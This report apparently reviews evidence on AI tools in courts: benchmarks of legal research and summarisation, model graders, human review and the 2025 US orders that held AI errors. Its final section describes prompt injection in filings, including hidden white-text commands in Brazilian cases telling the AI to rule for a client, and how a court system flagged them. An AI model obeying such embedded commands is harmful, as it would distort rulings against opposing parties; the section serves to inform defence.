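Westlaw's tool found nearly all the relevant provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions. Its errors are more dangerous for a law clerk, because a search that returns nothing looks like evidence that no such law exists. When the researchers selected three states at a time instead of all of them, 12 of 24 Lexis+ AI answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

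In one clear example of the outdated-law error, STARA reported that Michigan uses a method of calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The old rule is still printed in the state's code, and the question did not specify whether expired rules counted.

Of STARA's 181 apparent false findings, 135 were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised its accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues rechecked only a sample of the commercial tools' apparent errors, so those tools' scores may be a little too low. In the sample, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false findings were correct, too few to close the gap with STARA.

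A fifty-state survey is also harder than the single-state question a law clerk usually asks. Westlaw's survey feature accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions. The 58% is a reason for caution about that feature, but it does not measure the accuracy of Westlaw's other products.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) comes closer to everyday research. Vals AI, which benchmarks AI products, collected 200 questions on US law from large law firms and dropped one because of an error. In July 2025 it gave the rest to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

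The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of this score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. On accuracy alone, the AI products all scored about 80%. Graders gave partial credit, such as two points out of three for an answer with the right conclusion and some minor errors, so a score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong.

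The specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, where access to a legal database should help. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. The lawyers still did better on some questions that needed context. One was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker, and some AI products treated this securities question as one about real estate.

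The lawyers lost points partly because their short answers left out details on the graders' list. Each question also named the body of law to search, so the products did not have to identify it themselves, a step where they might have failed. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. The results are good evidence that some AI products can match or beat lawyers on a typical research question, but weak evidence about Westlaw, the tool federal judges use most.

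General chatbots without a legal database can still invent cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models used in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were fabricated or mismatched was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, so they take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so its rate may not hold for current models, but a court cannot assume that each new version fabricates less than the last.

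The federal survey includes an anecdote about a memo in which 10 of 11 cases were fake. At GPT-5.1's rate, a memo with 11 citations would contain 0.7 bad ones on average. A single memo can't show how often such errors occur, and neither can lists of court incidents. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, but nobody counts the AI-written citations that were correct.

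Research tools also have to recognise when a court has abandoned an earlier decision. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier cases each one overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all the overruled cases correctly in 73% of the 236 examples, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 but only 35% on those from 1810 to 1881, though there were just 17 of these. Commercial databases mark many overruled cases with editors' warnings, so a tool that uses those warnings could do better than a model working from the opinion alone.

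### Summaries of long case files

The largest recent test of legal summaries suggests that omission is a bigger problem than fabrication. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarising 100 civil rights lawsuits, most filed in 2025. The files ran from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), or very roughly 24,000 to 384,000 words. The 200-page motion described earlier would be near the lower end.

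Legal experts had already written a summary of each case for a public website. Each summary takes them one to four hours to write. Dou and colleagues compared the AI summaries with the experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items, such as the parties, the remedies they sought and the terms of any settlement. Legal researchers had helped to design the checklist for an earlier benchmark, *ExpertLongBench* (2025). The models' instructions included the checklist definitions.

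Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 55%. Ten of the 12 models had a precision at least ten points higher than their recall. A true fact that the expert left out lowers precision, and a partly matching answer may earn only half credit, so a third of Gemini's statements were not necessarily false. Its recall is more troubling, because nearly half of what the experts thought worth including was missing or incomplete.

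The omissions were very uneven. Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so those scores are rough. The likely cause, which matters in any court, is that a settlement usually appears once, near the end of a file, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. The mechanic's report in the pump case also appears only once.

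The summaries got worse as the files got longer, with Gemini's checklist score falling by about 10% between the shortest and longest files. On files of 256,000 tokens or more, the leading commercial models other than GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800 words, while the experts averaged about 1,200. Some facts may therefore be missing because the summaries were short, and a court could recover them by asking for a longer one.

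Another remedy is to have the model read the file in pieces and update a checklist after each one. This raised recall by an average of 28 points over the five leading models' summaries. But wrong entries from early pieces often stayed in the final checklist, so the clerk would have more false or irrelevant material to remove. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, have appeared since these tests and might omit much less.

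Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, from February 2025, compares AI summaries with lawyers' summaries, which *Gavel* does not. Law firms chose 20 documents and listed 197 points that the summaries should contain. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel covered 77% of them, the other three AI tools between 59% and 72%, and the lawyers 50%. An outsourcing firm recruited the lawyers, who thought they were doing ordinary client work. They had two weeks and tended to write short summaries. Law clerks who know their judge might do better, but the study did not include any.

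An AI summary may well be more complete than a busy lawyer's and still miss an important fact. One task was to write a paragraph on a new money-laundering rule. Most of the AI tools left out that investment advisers must report suspicious transactions only if they involve $5,000 or more. An adviser who relied on such a summary would not know which suspicious transactions to report.

The tools did better on narrow questions about a document than on summaries. On 30 such questions, CoCounsel scored 90%, the legal AI product Harvey 95% and the lawyers 70%. These scores are not strictly comparable with those from the summary test because the documents and marking points differed. But a narrow question does not require the tool to select the important points, which is where it fails most often when summarising.

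### Small error rates in long files

Suppose a summary must report 20 material points, and the tool has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong or leaving it out. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 points are right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%, so about 18% of summaries would contain at least one error. With 100 points, about 63% would. For only 1% of 20-point summaries to contain an error, the tool could fail on only about one point in 2,000.

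Errors are rarely fully independent. Character recognition might garble a page and make four points wrong at once. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 summaries of 20 points contain about 200 errors, whether or not the errors cluster. If they always came in groups of four, only 50 summaries, or 5%, would be faulty, but each would contain four errors.

Research answers show the same effect. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. Their most reliable system combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. On data protection, 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The independence formula predicts 24%. On the civil code, 1.2% of its claims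 lacked support and 8% of its answers contained at least one such claim, compared with a predicted 9%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 98.5% of a product's claims are supported, even if a law clerk finds a problem in one in five answers. A court should ask for the share of whole summaries or memos that contain a material error, because judges and clerks use the whole document.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. On 142 questions from an outside legal expert, the same system did worse, making unsupported claims in 23% of answers on data protection and 34% on the civil code. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. For this system on the French benchmark, the stricter rate is higher than the broad one (17% against 8%), which would be impossible if both compared the claims with the same text.

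### When one model grades another

Grading by hand is slow, so most large tests use one AI model to grade another. Vals AI estimated that one person would have needed more than 400 hours to mark all the answers in its February 2025 study, so it used a model instead. The model checked one required point at a time, which is easier than judging a whole summary.

Dou and colleagues spent 160 hours collecting human judgments to test the models they used as graders. The models did reasonably well at matching lists of facts, but on writing style even the best one agreed little with the human ratings (a kappa of 0.16), so a model that is useful for grading one part of a test can be nearly useless for grading another.

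Grading models also make mistakes on general summaries. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares their assessments with those of a human annotator on 492 sentences. The best model disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the weakest on up to 29%. This is a serious problem when the summaries are mostly accurate. For example, if 20 sentences in 1,000 are false and the grader is wrong about 10% of both true and false sentences, it flags 18 false sentences and 98 true ones, so about 84% of its warnings are mistaken.

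Legal citation checkers have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added AI-written descriptions of holdings, and had GPT-5 check the excerpts by searching legal sources. It found 84% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55% implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented holdings and 53% of wrong page numbers. Some failures occurred because the page numbers were not freely available.

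Model graders are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered a fact in a medical note and tested whether a grading model scored the damaged note below the intact one. Across eight designs, graders did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when one was removed (50% is chance). Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not help much.

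Asking the grader to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of notes with omissions. It also wrongly flagged 6% of sound notes. The numbers may differ for legal files, but the difficulty is the same because a missing fact leaves no text to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar fact-by-fact approach to help people spot omissions and unsupported claims.

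A court should be sceptical when a vendor reports a low omission rate from an AI grader that read only the file and the summary. The figure is much more reliable if the grader worked from a list of facts that people had checked.

### Handwriting, translation and unusual law

Some federal judges hope AI will help them with handwritten filings from people without lawyers. One told Jaitley and colleagues that it would be "amazing" if AI could decipher them, and another said reliable summaries or transcriptions would be "incredibly helpful". Neither judge described a test. The benchmarks above have no separate results for handwritten filings, so there is no good figure for how much less accurate tools are on them.

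The nearest evidence comes from Vals AI's February 2025 study, which included scanned court transcripts, some more than 900 pages long. The legal AI tool Harvey scored 78% on 30 questions about them, 17 points below its score on other documents. The lawyers in the study also scored 16 points lower on the transcripts, so the questions may have been harder. Professional reporters had typed the transcripts, which makes them much easier for character recognition software to read than a prisoner's petition written in pencil.

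It is unclear whether poor or non-legal wording causes more errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) calls this plausible, since people without lawyers may use everyday terms or start from a mistaken idea of the law, but does not measure it. Das and colleagues sorted their questions by the kind of person who might ask them. On the French civil code, a system using the small model Llama 3 8B gave unsupported claims in 80% of answers to citizens' questions and 26% of answers to legal experts' questions. With GPT-5 and the same search method, the rates were 3% for citizens' questions and 12% for experts' questions. A better model may therefore remove much of the disadvantage, although these were tidy benchmark questions and real petitions are often muddled.

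Questions with mistaken premises pose a more specific danger. One benchmark question asked how EU data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the law has no such requirement. On the expert-written questions about that law, the GPT-5 system made unsupported claims in 31% of answers to false-premise questions and 16% of answers to general research questions. Only 26 of the questions had a false premise, so the gap could be partly chance. In a court, a research tool might base its answer on a right that a petitioner wrongly believes she has, or miss a different right that she does have.

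The tests also don't show how well the tools handle translated text. Das and colleagues used English for one body of law and French for another, so their results can't separate the effect of language from that of subject. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a law expert rated English and Hindi summaries of Indian judgments for important information and factual consistency. But judgments are formal texts written by professionals, whereas a witness statement given through an interpreter may have lost a qualification before it reaches the tool.

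There is only indirect evidence that the tools are less accurate in unusual areas of law. Afane and colleagues cite studies that found uneven performance across legal fields, and their own tests of two commercial tools in one specialised field gave weak results. Models also had trouble with nineteenth-century opinions and rare settlement terms. But none of these studies compared one court tool's performance on common and rare types of case while keeping the length and difficulty of the files equal.

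An overall accuracy figure could easily hide differences between typed and handwritten filings. If a tool omits a material point in 5% of typed filings and 40% of handwritten ones, and a tenth of filings are handwritten, the overall omission rate is 8.5%. A court might accept that rate without noticing that people who write by hand, many of whom have no lawyer to correct the summary, face eight times the risk of an omission.

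## Whether human review catches the errors

Because of error rates like these, court rules require a person to check the output. This protects the parties only if that person does the check and notices the errors. Two American court orders from the summer of 2025 show what can happen when a draft is issued without review. There is less evidence on how well people check, and most of it comes from students and volunteers.

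### Two orders that skipped review

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal court in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed their complaints in a letter asking Neals for an explanation. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that were not in the cited sources, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to court decisions that do not contain them, and described motions to dismiss as denied when judges had granted them.

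In his reply, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, although his chambers and the intern's law school both prohibited it. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool whose results the law clerks verify. But this early draft reached the docket by mistake before that review.

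On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order stopping a state law from taking effect. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and cited declarations (written witness statements) from four people who do not appear in the record. Grassley (2025) wrote to him too. According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Here too, the court issued an early draft without the usual review.

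Both letters attribute the errors to a missed step, so they give little evidence of how many a normal review would have caught. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings. Grassley had asked each judge to describe his own part in the review, but neither letter describes how much of the draft the judge read before it went out. Some sentences are identical in both letters, including the admission that each document was "a draft that should have never been docketed", so the accounts may not be fully independent.

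Neals has since put his ban in writing for all law clerks and interns, and says he has strengthened his review policy. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff also print the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft.

A written ban is clearer than a verbal one, but the intern had already broken two sets of rules, and a ban does not help detect AI text once it is in a draft. Checking printed cases would expose an invented decision or quotation, but not the errors that Grassley listed in Wingate's order, which concerned the parties, a statute and the witnesses. The second clerk could find those by comparing the draft with the docket. Neither judge's letter mentions a safeguard at the docketing stage, where both drafts got through. A court could add one by requiring a named reviewer to sign off an opinion before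 the clerk's office dockets it.

### Who finds an error when no lawyer is looking

The parties' lawyers found the errors in both orders. In Mississippi it took them two days. Magnolia Tribune reports that both sides noticed the mistakes, and that the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs before asking Wingate to correct them. The New Jersey opinion stood for 22 days before the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court. The type of error may explain part of the difference, since the lawyers in a case already know who the parties are but have to look up a quotation to discover that it is false.

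These lawyers had a public document, access to legal databases, and clients who could pay them to check it, while a person without a lawyer may have only the document. Liu and colleagues point out that litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage in checking citations. Willison (2025) quotes a writer at the legal blog Above the Law who was reacting to a trial judge's order that relied on fake cases. The writer had expected a busy judge to sign one side's proposed order without checking its citations, because a poor opponent without a lawyer would not know to object. An appeals court stopped the trial judge's order, but only because someone appealed.

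No one outside chambers reads a memo that stays there. If Wingate's law clerk had described the four missing witnesses in a memo and the judge had written the order himself, he might have been persuaded by nonexistent testimony without naming the witnesses in the order. The lawyers would then have seen a surprising result, with nothing to show where it came from.

Even when lawyers find an error, the public may not learn that AI caused it. Wingate at first called his mistakes "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. He described the use of Perplexity in October, after Grassley's letter. Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them. That aim is sensible, but a version clearly marked as corrected, with the original attached, would also prevent reliance on the errors and would let other courts study what went wrong.

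### The Québec judgment and the count of known cases

The Québec judgment that prompted the urgency described earlier was a Superior Court ruling in a commercial fraud case worth more than $120 million. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. If the allegation is right, any checks the court made missed the fake citations, and the defendants who objected to them had a large sum at stake.

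A separate Québec dispute went to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker used instead of a court. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that his August 2025 award cited three non-existent court cases, a fake academic article and a non-existent arbitral award. Here too, the losing side challenged the decision.

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the best-known record of such incidents. It had 168 entries in early July 2025, according to Willison, and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Nearly all the entries concern material that parties put before a court, because Charlotin includes a case when the court has found or implied that a party relied on fabricated content. He also includes some judicial decisions in which somebody alleged AI use without confirmation, which he calls "a judgment call". The total therefore does not measure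 how often judges publish fabricated material, and errors in internal memos would almost never reach the database.

The same records do show that courts can catch fabrications in filings. National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counts 249 fictitious citations that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, but there is no matching count of those they missed. A law clerk also has less reason to distrust a summary from a tool the court approved than a judge has to distrust an argument from a party who wants to win.

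Reviewers also found errors in the asylum pilot described earlier, where specialists withdrew 9% of AI summaries. Those specialists were assigned to check summaries, whereas a law clerk usually checks one while trying to finish a memo. The pilot's published results do not include the number of faulty summaries the specialists missed.

### Experiments on people who use AI output

The experiments below tested judges, other legal professionals, students and members of the public, but no court clerks. None asked law clerks to find errors in an AI summary of a filing, and most measured only something close to error-catching.

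In the largest experiment, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. A district with median exposure to judges who had both the tool and its training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of the judges' writing improved slightly.

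Appeals are a weak measure of how well the judges checked, because a party appeals only if something looks wrong and an appeal seems worth the trouble. An omitted exhibit may never come to light. Still, a large increase in careless mistakes would probably have led to more appeals, so the result is mildly reassuring. The study also found that the targeted training moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take a lot of work to verify, and towards improving and summarising text. A court can copy that training directly, and reviewers have fewer errors to catch when people use the tool for things it does well.

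Judges also bring their own biases when they review AI output. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites studies of jurors and professional judges that found anchoring, hindsight bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view. It also cites work on asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though courts assigned cases at random. According to the paper, this research is far from a direct estimate of how often people's predictions are wrong. Confirmation bias is still a particular concern when checking summaries, because a law clerk who has accepted a summary may look mainly for passages that support it.

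Experience offers little protection from anchoring, at least in sentencing. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals read about a case and considered a proposed sentence before choosing their own. Their sentences moved towards the proposal even when they knew it was random, including when they had produced the number themselves by throwing dice. The researchers attribute this to the number bringing to mind arguments that fit it. A summary could work the same way. After reading that the dairy in the pump case complained too late, a law clerk may notice dates more easily than the exception for hidden defects. But the experiments used numbers rather than summaries, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

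Having a human in charge can also make people more willing to rely on a machine. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person, having been told that the two were equally accurate. When participants had to hand over the decision, 66% chose the algorithm. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the result, and they felt more confident in what they submitted. They also followed the algorithm's advice more closely than the human's, although the two were almost always identical, and overall accuracy fell when a person stayed in the loop. The task was far from legal work, but the experiment suggests that requiring human review could make a court more comfortable with a tool without making its output much more reliable.

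John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about how carefully they verify AI output. Students who had met fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had met none. Meeting fabrications may have made students more careful, or careful students may find more fabrications because they look for them. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these explanations. The students may also have overstated how carefully they check, since they rated themselves.

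In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Those with the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it lacked the detail of the excerpt. The comparison favours the excerpt, since a summary has to leave things out and no student had both texts. However, a judge who receives a summary without the filing is in the same position as the students who read only the summary.

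The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that law students who used AI early in a sequence of legal tasks performed better later, even without it. The study was a randomised controlled trial with about 100 upper-level students, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The result is some evidence against the worry that regular use of AI will weaken the skills reviewers need, though *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* also discusses the risks of revising a text with AI. Good legal analysis should help a reviewer, but the trial covered a short period and cannot show how two years of reading summaries instead of filings would affect a law clerk.

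Warning people about AI errors makes them more likely to check its work on some tasks but not others. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made the students significantly more likely to verify its summaries but had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, where few students checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline. Court staff also have deadlines, so an on-screen warning is unlikely to be enough to make them check.

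### What gets through in 1,000 summaries

These studies do not give a catch rate for court summaries, so this example uses invented figures. A court produces 1,000 summaries, of which 100 contain a material error. If reviewers catch 70% of the faulty summaries, 30 reach the judge uncorrected. If time pressure lowers the catch rate to 50%, 50 reach the judge.

The average can also obscure which errors remain. Suppose that half of the 100 faulty summaries contain a false statement and half omit something important. Reviewers who catch 90% of the false statements and 50% of the omissions have an overall catch rate of 70%. Of the 30 summaries they miss, five contain a false statement and 25 omit something important. A judge who later finds no invented witnesses might conclude that the review works well, although most of the remaining errors are omissions, which she is less likely to notice.

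A better tool reduces the number of errors but may also make reviewers less careful. If a law clerk reviews ten summaries a month and one in ten is faulty, she could find an error every month. If one in 100 is faulty, she could find about one a year, and after months of finding nothing she may decide that checking is a waste of time. Psychologists have similarly found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens in the review of court summaries.

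The clerk's loss of interest is partly rational. The 200-page motion described earlier has about 60,000 words, which takes four hours to read at 250 words a minute. If she reads every filing of that length in full, she reads for an average of 40 hours per faulty summary when one in ten is faulty, and 400 hours when one in 100 is. Few managers would pay for 400 hours of reading to find one omission, even if it could keep somebody in prison.

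Improvements in the tool may therefore help less than a court expects. If an update halves the number of faulty summaries from 100 to 50, but reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, 30 get through, the same number as before. If the catch rate had stayed at 70%, only 15 would. A court that cuts its review time after each good result could lose much of the benefit of a better model.

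### Ways to organise the check

Courts can organise the review in several ways, and the most thorough take the most time. The times below are rough estimates for the 200-page motion. They assume that the summary has 20 statements and that checking each one against a linked page takes a minute.

| Method | What it can find | Extra time per motion |
|---|---|---|
| Read the filing before the summary | False statements and omissions | 4 hours, or 30 minutes for the 25 pages of argument |
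| Check a random 5% in full | All types of error, but only in the sample | 12 minutes on average |
| Check a source link for each statement | False statements and misquotations | 20 minutes |
| Have a second person check | Whatever the first person missed | 20 minutes to 4 hours |
| Plant test errors | How often reviewers miss an error | Under a minute on average |

Research on anchoring gives the most support to reading the source first, because the law clerk then forms a view before the summary can influence it. But a full reading takes more time than most summaries save. A quicker method is to read each side's written argument, note the points that a good summary must cover, and then open the summary. This should show whether the summary omits anything the lawyers stressed. It won't show that the summary omits an email on page 140 that neither side mentioned. Evidence is more likely to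 go unmentioned when one side has no lawyer.

A court could test with its own staff whether reading a filing before its AI summary helps reviewers catch enough additional errors to justify the time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* provides a usable design. In that study, 150 people in Spain decided whether defendants were guilty, with deliberately wrong support from an AI system. Some had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer first. The participants were laypeople, and their task was simpler than reviewing a motion. A court could run the same comparison with law clerks, using old motions and summaries that contain known errors.

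Source links make checking faster, but not necessarily more accurate. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* cites research by Norkute and colleagues, who found that highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent on editing and increased their trust. The added trust is useful only if the summary is accurate, and a reviewer who finds that the first five of 20 links work may not open the rest.

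The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* is also meant to catch omissions. One AI model lists the facts in the transcript with page and line numbers, and the system marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary. It also flags statements that go beyond their source. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony gives the amount without saying that it was life insurance. The paper does not test whether the system helps reviewers. If the model that lists the facts misses the mechanic's report in the pump case, the system will not flag its omission from the summary.

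The simplest way to check a case citation is to have somebody produce the decision. Justice David Masuhara of the Supreme Court of British Columbia told National that he asks parties for the decisions themselves, not just names and citations, because anyone who has to find the full text of a fake case will discover that there is none. Wingate's printed copies serve the same purpose inside chambers. Producing a decision takes a few minutes per case, but somebody still has to read it to see whether the draft describes it correctly. Automated citation checkers can do part of the search, but Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps for each short excerpt from a brief.

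A second reviewer helps most when the two people work independently. In the example of 100 faulty summaries, the first reviewer misses 30. If the second catches 70% of those, nine remain. If the second assumes that a colleague has already done the work and catches only 30%, 21 remain. Even two careful people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so more than nine would probably remain. Wingate has not published any results from his new procedure. A court could make the reviews more independent by giving the second clerk the filing and the summary without the first clerk's corrections, but small chambers may not have a second clerk available.

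An office has time to fully check a random sample of summaries, but doing so corrects very few errors directly. Checking 50 of the 1,000 summaries takes 200 hours and should find about five of the 100 faulty ones. The checks are useful because they show how the tool fails, especially through omissions that law clerks would not report because they never noticed them. The reviewer should not know which summaries are in the sample, or she may take more care with those.

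Planting errors in the summaries tests the reviewers rather than the tool. A supervisor could alter 20 of the 1,000 summaries, for example by deleting the mechanic's report or changing "may have seen" to "saw", and keep a private list of the changes. If reviewers find 14 of the 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Airport security uses a similar method, with software that adds fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by giving them more to find. Altering the 20 summaries would take the supervisor five hours at 15 minutes each.

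A planted error could reach a judge. Using old, closed cases avoids this risk, but reviewers may recognise them as a test and try harder. If a court uses live cases, the supervisor has to correct every altered summary before it leaves the review queue, whether or not the reviewer found the error. Because two early drafts reached public dockets in 2025, a court should start with closed cases.

Which motions a court checks matters as much as how it checks them. With 200 hours of reading time, it could fully check 50 motions chosen at random, or 50 from people without lawyers, where nobody outside the court is likely to notice an omission. The random sample would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, while the targeted one would probably prevent more harm. The court could also check 25 of each, which is enough to reveal a common fault but too few to rule out a rare one.

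## How a filing can manipulate the tool that reads it

A party can plant something in a filing to change what the court's software produces. Unlike a supervisor who plants errors to test reviewers, the court has no list of what was planted. Checks designed for accidental errors may not work against someone who is trying to get past them.

### Why courts are exposed

A court has to accept filings from anyone who follows its rules, whereas most organisations have some say over whose documents they give to an AI tool. Nearly every filing also comes from someone who wants to win. Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), a paper from a Brazilian law firm, points out that the filer has complete control of a document until it reaches the court. The judge and the opposing lawyer then open it, and they normally have neither the tools nor a duty to check for content that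 isn't visible on the page.

A tool that summarises a whole case file reads both sides' documents together. In the pump dispute, an instruction hidden in one of the seller's exhibits could change how the tool describes the dairy's evidence. The seller might not know the instruction is there, because the exhibit could have come from a supplier or an expert witness.

A litigant can also spend weeks trying different wordings on a chatbot at home, while the court sees only the version she files. Publishing a list of the court's AI products makes this easier, because a cheat then knows which products to practise on. The list is still worth publishing, because news reports have already named the tools in several courts and honest parties need the information more than cheats do.

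A filing can manipulate a language model because the model receives the court's instructions and the party's filing as one stream of text. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that nothing inside the model reliably makes it treat the filing only as material to analyse. Developers can label the filing as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands in it, which helps but does not guarantee that the model will ignore them.

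Legal documents make the model's task harder because they are full of requests. In a motion, a party asks the court to grant something, and a proposed order is written as if the judge had already agreed. A law clerk knows that these words are addressed to the judge, who may refuse. The model has to work out from the text alone whether a sentence is ordinary advocacy or a command to the model.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the command into the tool. Courts mainly face the indirect kind, in which the command arrives inside a document that somebody else gives to the tool. The person running the tool may not know the command is there.

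### From a judge's warning to the first sanctions

The Louisiana appeals court judge Scott Schlegel had read about academics hiding words in papers to influence automated reviews. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* (November 2025), he wondered whether litigants would try the same with courts. He imagined a summary that ignores one side's argument, a compliance check that approves a defective filing, and a sorting system that moves a case to the front of the queue. He called this a thought exercise, said he was not a security expert, and hoped that suppliers already removed hidden text. In the same month, the state court in Rondônia, Brazil (TJRO), published *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário*, a technical note on preventing malicious commands in documents.

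Six months later, a real case came before a Brazilian court. On 12 May 2026, the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers who had put white text on a white background in a worker's statement of claim. According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the hidden text was meant to produce a superficial defence that would leave the worker's documents unchallenged. The target was probably the defendant's lawyers, although OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, notes that the text could also have distorted a draft decision if the court had used AI to analyse the claim. The defendant never filed a response, according to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, so there may have been no defence lawyer to mislead.

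The court did have an AI system, Galileu, which a regional labour court in southern Brazil developed and the country's labour courts have since adopted widely. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, report that Galileu flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed it. Together, the two lawyers had to pay 10% of the claim's value, about 84,250 reais (US$16,000), and the court reported them to the bar.

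The regional labour court for Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, ruled on a similar case on 1 July. A motorcycle courier had appealed over unpaid overtime and other claims against his former employer. While the reporting judge's staff were preparing her draft decision, Galileu flagged "anomalous imperative behaviour" (in translation) and highlighted two words. Staff copied the text of the appeal into a word processor and found, below the lawyer's signature, a one-line command in white type to rule for his client. The court's technology department confirmed the finding.

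The Bahia court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim for litigating in bad faith and another 30,000 reais for an offence against the dignity of justice. It also referred him to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The reporting judge, Léa Nunes, wanted to fine the courier too, but her two colleagues held that he had taken no part in the deception.

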